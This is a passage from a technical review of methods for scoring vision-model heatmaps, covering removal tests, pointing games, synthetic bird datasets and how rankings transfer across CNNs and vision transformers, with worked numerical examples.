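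Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, called this class information leakage and analysed it with mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the test deleted, and $x'$ the damaged photograph. The information that the photograph still holds about the class is

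$$I(C; x') = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information about the class that the photograph adds for someone who already knows the mask, and this is what a removal test should measure. The second term is the leak, the information that the mask reveals by itself. The last term offsets the leak by the amount that the mask would still add for someone who has the damaged photograph. With a fixed fill, anyone can see the mask in the damaged photograph, so the last term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the leak. Rong and colleagues found that the mask alone held almost as much information about the class as the damaged photograph did. The retrained networks could therefore have got nearly all their accuracy from the outlines of the holes.

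Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), hides the outline of the deleted pixels by filling each one with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus a little noise. ROAD also drops the retraining, so it needs much less compute and runs the test on the original network.

However, without retraining, the first objection returns in a milder form. A smooth smear looks less odd than a black square, but the network hasn't trained on smears either, and a large one may still show the outline of the deleted region. Interpolation also restores much of the content when the deleted pixels are scattered, which may be why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAD too. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) says that ROAD works only for images, because it assumes that neighbouring values are similar.

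### Making deletions familiar during training

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse et al., 2024) takes a different approach, in-domain deletion, which trains the model on images with deleted patches before the test. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain* describes a related technique, in which researchers train a proxy model on photographs after masking each pixel with a probability of 50%.

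Unlike ROAR's masks, random masks don't depend on any heatmap, so one trained network can serve for every method and every level of deletion. They also carry no information about the class, so training doesn't reward the network for using the masks' outlines. If researchers compute the heatmaps on this network too, they explain and test the same model, and the test comes close to meeting the validity condition.

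The tested network is still not the one that someone wanted to explain. Training with missing patches may well change what a network computes, because relying on several patches helps when any one of them can be missing. A high score therefore supports a heatmap method on networks trained this way, and applying that result to an ordinary network is an extrapolation. The problem disappears if the developer deploys the adapted network, though the extra training may reduce its accuracy.

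### Removal scores on vision transformers

Work from 2026 still uses the plain test. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced BiCAM, a heatmap method for vision transformers that combines attention with gradients and keeps negative evidence as well as positive. To score it, they set the 196 patches of each photograph to zero one at a time, in both orders, and subtracted one area from the other. On ImageNet they obtained these areas:

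| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| LRP-based | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM has the best difference, but AGCAM, an earlier method that also combines attention and gradients, does slightly better when the most important patches are deleted first. BiCAM leads overall because it is better at identifying the patches that the network can do without. This makes sense because BiCAM keeps negative evidence, so it ranks patches that count against the class last.

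Su and Luo report that their improvements are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the objection about damaged photographs still applies fully to patches set to zero.

BiCAM's result also depends on its temperature setting, which controls how sharply the method concentrates on a few patches. On VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 gave differences of 0.447, 0.463 and 0.490. This spread of 0.043 is larger than BiCAM's 0.036 lead over AGCAM on the same photographs. Su and Luo chose a temperature of 2, which gave the best overlap with the outlines of objects but not the best removal score.

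### Heatmaps trained on the test

Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores. Their method, AHA, takes a photograph and a class and outputs a heatmap. During training, it averages the heatmap over a grid of regions, ranks the regions, deletes and inserts them in rank order, and runs the classifier on the results. Training adjusts the heatmap network to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score, while keeping the classifier's weights fixed.

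Ranking is an obstacle to this kind of training because a small change in the importances usually doesn't change the order, so the scores stay the same and the gradient is zero. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly deleted and every small change affects the scores.

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AHA's trained network reached a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, averaged over three fills. TIS reached 0.142 and 0.638. AHA can also adjust to the test photograph for a few steps, using the same two scores as its objective. After three steps it reached 0.122 and 0.649, better than every competitor on both scores.

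These numbers show that the optimisation worked, but not that the heatmaps are faithful. Training can exploit any flaw in how the scores measure faithfulness. A heatmap could score well by highlighting pixels whose deletion confuses the classifier, even if the deletion is small and removes no evidence. Schinagl and colleagues recognised this risk, so they trained on whole regions instead of single pixels, varied the size and position of the grid, and penalised isolated peaks.

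They also tested AHA on scores it had not trained on. It came first on ROAD, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA. On MAS, which takes the sizes of the importances into account, MDA beat it by 0.497 to 0.471. These results are evidence against AHA simply exploiting one kind of fill. But ROAD and MAS are also removal tests, so a quirk in how the classifier responds to missing regions could raise all the scores.

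Without the extra steps, a trained AHA network produces a heatmap from the photograph and the class alone. The classifier it explains influences the heatmap only through AHA's training. Replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers after training would not change the heatmap, so AHA fails the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues by construction, despite its excellent removal scores.

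Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and trained the classifier for another epoch. It then recognised 100% of the sunglasses photographs with a circle. The heatmap network had been trained for the original classifier, and in the example they present, its single-pass heatmap missed this shortcut and still highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The importance moved to the circle only after the network took extra steps on the altered classifier.

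### A heatmap borrowed from another model

If removal scores measured how well a heatmap describes one particular network, heatmaps made for a different network should score badly. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA for ViT-B/32, which divides photographs into larger patches than ViT-B/16 does, and tested its heatmaps on ViT-B/16. These heatmaps scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 when AHA was trained for ViT-B/16, so some of the score is specific to the model. But they still scored higher than MDA's heatmaps, which scored 0.624 despite being optimised on ViT-B/16 one photograph at a time. When AHA was trained for ViT-B/16 and tested on ViT-B/32, its heatmaps scored 0.683, below MDA's 0.708.

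Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, provide a broader comparison in an appendix. They edited CLIP-based classifiers by adding a fixed vector to their weights, which enabled each classifier to output a heatmap along with its prediction. To see whether these heatmaps were faithful, they compared four rankings of the patches on each edited classifier:

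- the classifier's own new heatmap;
- a heatmap from Kernel SHAP, which hides many random combinations of patches and estimates each patch's average effect;
- a Kernel SHAP heatmap computed on a separate model, the same classifier before the edit;
- a random ranking.

Ten datasets and four removal scores give 40 comparisons. The classifier's own heatmap beat the random ranking in all 40, which the paper presents as part of the evidence that this heatmap is faithful. But the heatmap from the separate model also beat the random ranking in all 40. The paper's table shows that it also beat the Kernel SHAP heatmap computed on the edited classifier itself in 22 of the 40, with one tie.

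Beating a random ranking is therefore poor evidence that a heatmap describes the network under test. In the four-patch example, the heatmap that wrongly put the cow first also beat the random average. A random ranking spreads its early deletions over sky, walls and other irrelevant areas, so almost any heatmap that concentrates on the relevant part of the scene will do better, even if it was made without using that network.

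Two other explanations for the borrowed heatmap's success are more charitable to Kernel SHAP. The separate model is closely related to the edited classifier, and their average accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points. If the two depend on nearly the same patches, a faithful heatmap of one is approximately faithful to the other. Kernel SHAP is also noisy with the 500 combinations used here. Two independent runs on the same model shared only about three or four of their ten highest-ranked patches, compared with the two expected by chance. The heatmap that lost 22 comparisons was therefore a rough estimate, and its losses are weak evidence of how a precise one would have done.

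Yoshikawa and colleagues obtain the vector they add by training a model to reproduce Kernel SHAP heatmaps. In another experiment, they shuffled the heatmaps among the photographs before training, so that a picture of a dog might come with the heatmap for a truck. The resulting vector still achieved 96% of the original improvement in rank correlation with the correct Kernel SHAP heatmaps, but only 57% of the improvement in identifying the single most important patch. Much of the ranking therefore seems to come from regularities that hold across photographs, such as a tendency for the important patches to lie near the centre. The experiment was a single training run and measured agreement with Kernel SHAP instead of removal scores. Even so, it suggests two controls that are harder to beat than a random ranking: the average heatmap over many photographs, and a heatmap from another network with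 similar accuracy.

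## Test images built so that the right heatmap is known

Removal tests damage photographs to estimate what a network depends on. Researchers can also build test images for which they know part of the correct heatmap in advance. If an image contains four photographs and only one shows a goldfish, a heatmap for "goldfish" should highlight that one.

### Pointing games

In the grid pointing game, researchers tile $n \times n$ photographs of different classes into a single image, run the network on it and compute a heatmap for one of the classes. The localisation score is the share of the positive importance that falls inside the cell showing that class. Write $A^+(p)$ for the importance of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. The score for cell $i$, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, define it, is

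$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2} \sum_{p \in \text{cell } j} A^+(p)}$$

Suppose a 2 by 2 grid shows a goldfish, a fire engine, a teapot and a castle, and the positive importances for "goldfish" in those cells add up to 6, 2, 1 and 1 respectively. The score is 6/10, or 0.6. A perfect heatmap scores 1, and a uniform one scores $1/n^2$ on an $n$ by $n$ grid, which is 0.25 here. Negative importance has no effect, so the score would still be 0.6 if the fire engine's cell also contained a total of −5.

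The energy pointing game uses one ordinary photograph and a bounding box, a rectangle a person drew around the object. The score is the positive importance inside the box divided by all the positive importance. A uniform heatmap's score equals the fraction of the photograph that the box covers, so almost any heatmap scores well when the object is large.

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report both scores for vision transformers. Their heatmap method, also called DAVE, starts from the gradient but treats the attention weights and other input-dependent factors as constants. It averages the result over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the photograph, then multiplies the average by the input. The table gives scores in percent for a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and for a DINO backbone with a linear head. The DINO head was trained with cross-entropy, and the choice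 of training loss affects grid scores.

| Method | Grid, ViT-B/16 | Energy, ViT-B/16 | Grid, DINO | Energy, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 32.7 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 80.1 | 29.0 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 60.8 | 37.5 | 76.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 78.6 | 51.3 | 83.4 |

The same method can score very differently in the two games. LeGrad, which uses the gradients of the attention maps, has the second-best energy score on DINO, but its grid score is barely above the 25% that a uniform map would get. A heatmap that covers whatever object is present does well in the energy game, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object. In a grid with four objects, the heatmap also has to distinguish between classes.

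Wróbel and colleagues also applied DAVE to a B-cos vision transformer. DAVE scored 84.0% on grids and 78.6% on boxes, compared with 79.7% and 69.4% for the network's own heatmap. DAVE averages over altered copies of the photograph, so its heatmap is no longer an exact breakdown of the logit for the original, but it localises better. It might also better predict the effect of removing pixels, since removing them changes the weights in a B-cos network, but localisation scores don't measure that.

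### When the network relies on the background

Both games assume that the evidence for a class lies where the class appears. This assumption fails for the earlier cow classifier, whose logit is $1\,x_1 + 4\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is cow shape and $x_2$ is grass. If the bounding box covers only the cow in the meadow, the faithful heatmap gets an energy score of 20%, while the unfaithful one, which swaps the two importances, gets 80%.

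Rao and colleagues object to bounding boxes because networks also use context. The grid game partly solves this problem by counting the whole photograph, including the grass, as the correct region. But the problem remains if another cell contains the same background. Suppose the grid also shows a sheep in a meadow, whose grass adds 4 to the cow logit, and the other two cells add nothing. The faithful heatmap for "cow" now has 5 in the cow's cell and 4 in the sheep's, so it scores 5/9, or 0.56, while the unfaithful one has 5 and 1 and scores 5/6, or 0.83.

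To prevent this, Rao and colleagues use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. They reason that a photograph the network confidently assigns to one class should contain little evidence for another. However, softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If the sheep photograph has a sheep logit of 9 and a cow logit of 4, the network is 99.3% confident that it shows a sheep, even though the grass is strong evidence for "cow".

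Rao and colleagues found a real case in a grid with photographs of two dog breeds in opposite corners. The network classified each photograph correctly when it was shown alone, but in the grid, features of one dog influenced the logit for the other breed. A heatmap that highlighted both dogs would accurately show what influenced the logit, but it would lose points.

In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of the highlighted pixels separately from their location. They study segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and explain the average probability of a class inside the object's true outline. They hide the 20% of pixels inside the outline that a heatmap ranks highest and record the relative fall in this probability. They then do the same for the pixels outside the outline.

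On Pascal VOC, hiding pixels inside the outline lowered the probability by an average of 29% when a gradient-based method selected them, and by 52% when RIA, a form of occlusion, did. RIA did better partly because the test scores heatmaps with much the same operation that RIA uses to create them. But RIA's heatmaps were less stable. Their average correlation with heatmaps for slightly altered photographs was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the gradient-based method.

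Sakib and colleagues' leakage score depends on how much the network uses the background as well as on the heatmap. They treat a large effect from hiding outside pixels as a fault, but hiding those pixels can change the output only if the network responds to them, so the heatmap may have correctly found context that the network uses. The test also hides the highest-ranked fifth of outside pixels even when the heatmap gives all of them almost no importance.

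With the gradient-based method, the average size of the outside effect was about 2.57 times the original probability for DeepLabV3, but only 0.27 and 0.12 times for the other two networks. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so hiding the background must have greatly raised DeepLabV3's probability for the class in some photographs. Either the network treated the background as evidence against the class, or it responded erratically to the fill.

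### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues removed the uncertainty about what the network uses by changing the network. In their DiFull setting, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification head, so the logit for the goldfish photograph depends only on that photograph's cell. Any importance that a heatmap for this logit assigns to another cell is certainly wrong, whatever the network has learned, because the other cells are not connected to the logit, a guarantee that removal tests cannot provide.

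They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and explained the head for the top-left one. This exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the logit depends on it. A less strict setting, DiPart, keeps separate heads but lets the convolutional layers take input from slightly across the borders between cells. The results were similar.

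Grad-CAM, which did well on ordinary grids, highlighted both copies of the repeated class. Suppose one channel has a single activation per cell, equal to 1 in the two goldfish cells and 0 in the others. The gradient of the top-left logit is 0.4 in the top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the four cells, which gives 0.1, and multiplies every activation by that average. Both goldfish cells receive 0.1, so the score is 0.5. Multiplying the activation and the gradient cell by cell would instead give 0.4 to the correct goldfish and 0 to the other.

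This error does not arise when Grad-CAM explains the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. The network averages each channel over the grid before a linear head, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position and Grad-CAM's averaging loses no information. The error matters for networks whose heads treat positions differently, such as Rao and colleagues' example of a model that has learned to rely on one fixed region of the image.

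Input times gradient and integrated gradients were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. RISE did poorly because it gives a pixel credit whenever a mask that leaves the pixel visible gets a high score, even if other visible pixels produced that score.

A perfect DiFull score is a weak result by itself. A heatmap could put all its importance on an arbitrary corner of the correct cell and still score 1, because the test doesn't specify which pixels within a cell should matter. So Rao and colleagues call passing the test necessary but not sufficient. The methods that did so well on DiFull did badly on ordinary grids when applied to the pixels. Their positive importance was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it.

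Grad-CAM did better on ordinary grids partly because it had less to explain. It usually explains only how the last convolutional layer leads to the logit, whereas integrated gradients usually explains the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods to the same layer, the gap largely disappeared. At the last layer, input times gradient and integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM, and at the input, Grad-CAM localised very poorly.

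Blurring the heatmaps narrowed the gap too. Suppose half the pixels in the correct cell have an importance of 3 and half −1, while in each of the other three cells half have 2 and half −2. The score sets negative values to zero, which leaves an average per pixel of 1.5 in the correct cell and 1 in each of the others, so the result is 1.5/4.5, or 0.33. Averaging neighbouring pixels first gives 1 in the correct cell and 0 elsewhere, for a perfect score. The original heatmap already contained this difference, but setting negative values to zero kept the noise from cancelling out.

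In VGG11, a small convolutional network, integrated gradients at the input outscored Grad-CAM at the last layer after a blur 257 pixels wide. Each cell in these grids was only 224 pixels wide, so the blurred heatmap could show which photograph mattered but not much about which part of it did. Blurring did not help input times gradient in ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which rescales activations around zero and so scrambles the signs of later contributions. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped there either.

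*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the experiments to seven convolutional networks and added LRP, which was the best method overall. LRP's success depended on $\gamma$, a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. At the input, LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ at 0.01 or below and well with $\gamma$ at 0.1 or above. The main configuration used the $z^+$ rule, equivalent to an infinite $\gamma$, in most convolutional layers.

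This is surprising because $z^+$ heatmaps depend so little on the later layers. But the main configuration used a version of the basic LRP rule in the top dense layers, which determine which areas count for or against the class. The $z^+$ rule then carries those signs down to the pixels. The grid game measures only whole cells, so LRP can score well even if the detail inside a cell is nearly the same for every class, as Sixt and colleagues' results suggest.

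Rao and colleagues also showed that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make LRP give high importance to pixels that don't affect those outputs. Choosing an LRP rule therefore requires care, even when its localisation scores are excellent.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that a grid is also an unusual input for a network that has seen only single photographs. They built a dataset of computer-generated birds, which later work on concept directions also uses. Each bird has one of 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which gives 2,592 possible combinations, of which 50 serve as species. The training set has 50,000 images with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints, and the test set has 500.

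Because a program draws the birds, it can leave out the beak without making a hole in the picture. Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five parts from the birds in half of the training images. For these images, they counted every species that matched the remaining parts as correct. The networks had therefore already learned from birds with missing parts, so this test comes much closer to the validity condition than deleting pixels from ordinary photographs.

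To measure how well a heatmap ranks the parts, Hesse and colleagues add up its importance values within each part. They also remove each part in turn and record the change in the logit. The single-deletion score is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the importance sums and the logit changes. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet one at a time lowers the logit by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and a heatmap ranks the parts as wings, beak, tail, feet, eyes. Four parts are each one place off, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 4/120 = 0.8$ and the score is 0.9. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

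Target sensitivity tests whether a heatmap changes as it should with the class. Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image. The heatmap for each species should give more importance to the parts that the bird shares with that species. Random heatmaps score about 0.5 here too. A completeness score combines several checks of whether a heatmap identifies all the parts that matter and omits those that don't. The overall score is the average of these three scores.

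| Method | Network | Completeness | Single deletion | Target sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet's own heatmap | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer-LRP | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
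| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| B-cos heatmap | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

BagNet ranked first. It scores small patches of the image separately and combines the results, so a heatmap can represent almost everything it does. Its high rank may be due more to the network's simplicity than to how it produces heatmaps. Integrated gradients was the most consistent of the methods that work on all three standard networks. Grad-CAM ranked near the top on VGG16, but its target sensitivity was at chance level on the vision transformer. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because retraining a network shifted the average score by up to 0.04.

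Nearly every method did worst on single deletion. The heatmaps were much better at finding the parts that mattered than at ranking them. Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.59, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18. Even the highest score among all 24 combinations of method and network, 0.79 for RISE on the vision transformer, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

Attention rollout scored 0.76 on single deletion, higher than integrated gradients or Chefer-LRP on the same transformer, although it produces the same heatmap for every class. One possible reason is that the test adds up importance within each part, so even a uniform heatmap ranks large parts above small ones. If the network also relies more on large parts, a uniform heatmap would beat a random ranking without containing any information about the network. It would therefore be a useful control for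 this test.

Removing one part at a time also ignores interactions between parts, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network recognises a species if it sees either the tail or the wings. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a measured importance of zero. A heatmap that highlights both then loses points, even though the network would fail if both were missing.

The dataset allows a direct check of the assumption behind the pointing games. When Hesse and colleagues removed the background objects one by one, the logit fell by less than 5% at least 99% of the time for the three standard networks and 87% of the time for the B-cos network. The standard networks therefore relied almost entirely on the birds, so experiments on them cannot determine whether a heatmap would show that a network relied on something else.

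### Artefacts that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artefacts in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to a user who did not know which artefact to look for. The explanations included heatmaps, methods based on human concepts, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction.

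The explanations were ineffective in this situation, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap can show which area of an image a network uses, but not which property of that area. If a network recognises cows by the blur behind them, a faithful heatmap highlights the background, and a user might conclude that the network relies on grass. Schinagl and colleagues, by contrast, planted a visible white circle beside sunglasses and knew to look for it.

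Adebayo and colleagues also found heatmaps that indicated a model relied on an artefact when it did not. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input could plausibly produce this error, because conspicuous shapes in the photograph tend to remain visible in their heatmaps. A highlighted artefact is therefore a reason to suspect that the network uses it, but not proof.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even when the artefact is unknown. A user who suspects a particular artefact can test for it more directly. For example, sharpening the blurred background while leaving the cow unchanged would show whether the logit depends on the blur.

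## Whether the scores agree: thirteen methods on eight networks

Removal tests and localisation scores rank heatmap methods, but each ranking comes from particular networks and one way of scoring. Using the top-ranked method on another network assumes that the ranking carries over. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, using 13 heatmap methods on eight networks.

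The comparison used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds an exact outline of the object to ImageNet photographs. One network was ResNet-50, and the other seven were vision transformers of several designs. In ViT-B/16, every patch attends to every other patch. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, PVT-v2 merges patches before comparing them, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax inside attention with a linear formula that needs less computation. Eleven of the thirteen methods ran on all eight networks. Attention rollout and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention layers, ran only on ViT-B/16.

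Before scoring a heatmap, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every importance and rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1. This puts all methods on one scale, but it discards the signs. Suppose that hiding three regions one at a time lowers the logit by 3, lowers it by 1 and raises it by 2. A heatmap of 3, 1 and −2 predicts these changes with a correlation of 1, but normalising it reduces the correlation to 0.40.

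The five scores came from Quantus, an open-source library that sorts scores for explanations into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and axiomatic tests (which check mathematical properties such as completeness). Two of the five are faithfulness scores. The faithfulness correlation hides a random set of 224 pixels, records the change in the output, repeats this 20 times and correlates the changes with the total importance of each set. The faithfulness estimate is similar but hides the photograph 448 pixels at a time. The pointing game checks whether the single most important pixel falls inside a box around the object. Max-sensitivity measures how stable a heatmap is, and sparseness how compact it is.

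### Why a stable or compact map can be false

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in a heatmap $\phi$ when the photograph $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta$:

$$\text{MS} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|$$

Software estimates the maximum from random samples. Nishankar and colleagues drew three per photograph. A lower score means a more stable heatmap. A related score, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides the change in the heatmap by the change in the photograph.

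A method that returned the same picture for every photograph would get a perfect robustness score of zero. A correct map can also be unstable. If a logit equals the larger of two inputs, the gradient is (1, 0) at the point (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). The gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes at both points, even though it flips between them. Some robustness scores therefore compare the change in the heatmap with the change in the network's activations or logits.

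Sparseness is the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality. With the $n$ absolute importances sorted from smallest, $a_{(1)}$, to largest, $a_{(n)}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,a_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_{(i)}}$$

It is 0 for a uniform map and approaches 1 when one pixel out of many holds all the importance. Another score, complexity, is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total. Low entropy means a simple map. For the earlier photograph of a cow in a meadow, the scores are:

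| Near grass, far grass, cow, sky | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0 (faithful) | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5 (all on the sky) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 (uniform) | 0 | 1.39 |

The map that assigns all importance to the sky gets the best value on both scores, though the sky adds nothing to the logit. Neither score's formula uses the network.

Both formulas also ignore the positions of the pixels, so shuffling a heatmap leaves its score unchanged. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of this in a benchmark of 17 methods, where the compactness scores ranked Grad-CAM's tidy blobs below LRP's scattered pixels. On images, LRP came first for compactness but between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven faithfulness scores. Expected gradients, which averages over several baselines, came last for compactness but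 was one of the best methods for faithfulness.

Attention rollout produces stable maps that carry little information. On ViT-B/16, it had the best max-sensitivity of all 13 methods, 0.09, but a Gini index of only 0.13. Its peak fell inside the object's box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point.

### How much the rankings change between networks

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same $n$ items. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are no ties, then

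$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and zero on average for unrelated ones. Four of the pointing-game results serve as an example:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Rank | EfficientViT-B2 | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 1 | 0.55 | 4 | 9 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 3 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
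| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 4 | 0.66 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. But SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the photograph), LIME and the plain gradient are in the same order on both networks, so the correlation would be 1 without Grad-CAM.

The full pointing-game results follow a similar pattern. Nishankar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.35 across all pairs of networks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. They conclude that rankings transfer only weakly between networks. But Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ account for much of the disagreement. Without these two, the published scores give a correlation of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, and an average of roughly 0.6 over all pairs.

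This largely reconciles the result with that of Klein and colleagues, who found that rankings usually carried over between architectures, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. A ranking from ResNet-50 is therefore a fair guide to how most other methods will rank in the pointing game on other networks, but a poor one for the Grad-CAM family.

Nishankar and colleagues report this average only for the pointing game. They also ran a Friedman test on each score, which checks whether methods keep a consistent order across networks. For $k$ methods and $N$ networks, its statistic $\chi^2$ converts into an average rank correlation:

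$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{\chi^2}{k-1} - 1\right)$$

With 11 methods and eight networks, the published statistics give these averages:

| Score | $\chi^2$ | Average rank correlation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Max-sensitivity | 36.8 | 0.38 |
| Pointing game | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 22.9 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 8.6 | −0.02 |

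Rankings by sparseness transfer best, and rankings by the two faithfulness scores transfer worst. Sparseness rankings probably transfer well because of how the methods draw their maps. Whatever the network has learned, LIME assigns importance to whole regions, and Grad-CAM usually assigns it to a 7 by 7 grid. Nishankar and colleagues warn that such maps can look compact simply because they are coarse.

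### Why the Grad-CAM family breaks down

Grad-CAM relies on the assumption that each cell of the last grid describes the matching part of the photograph. In EfficientViT, attention has already mixed information from the whole image into every cell, so a Grad-CAM map could describe the last grid accurately and still point to the wrong part of the photograph. In 20 photographs, Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of EfficientViT's last activations varied about half as much across positions as that of Swin-B's. This supports their explanation that the mixing caused the failure, but doesn't prove it.

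Grad-CAM++ has a numerical problem as well. It gives each position its own weight, which depends on the second and third derivatives of the logit, $g_2$ and $g_3$, with respect to the activation there:

$$\alpha = \frac{g_2}{2g_2 + S g_3}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the channel's activations. If $g_2 = 1$, the weight is 10 when $S g_3 = -1.9$ and 100 when $S g_3 = -1.99$. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the denominator can approach zero when every patch attends to every other. On ViT-B/16, max-sensitivity was 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin-B it was about 0.2 for both.

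A few photographs dominate that average of 17.2. In a repeat with 100 photographs, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a worst value of 523. The repeat also used different software, and Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27, a sevenfold change that is larger than many of the differences between methods.

### How much the scores disagree on one network

Two localisation scores can give very different impressions of the same map. Nishankar and colleagues also measured, for six of the methods, the share of a heatmap's importance that falls inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map scores 0.18 on this measure. VarGrad, in the table below, is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph.

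| Method and score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, peak in box | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM, share in outline | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, peak in box | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad, share in outline | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM scored perfectly on Swin-B even though about half the importance it assigned lay outside the object. When the target was the object's exact outline, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The outline is a stricter test of location than the box, but it has the same problem when a network uses the background.

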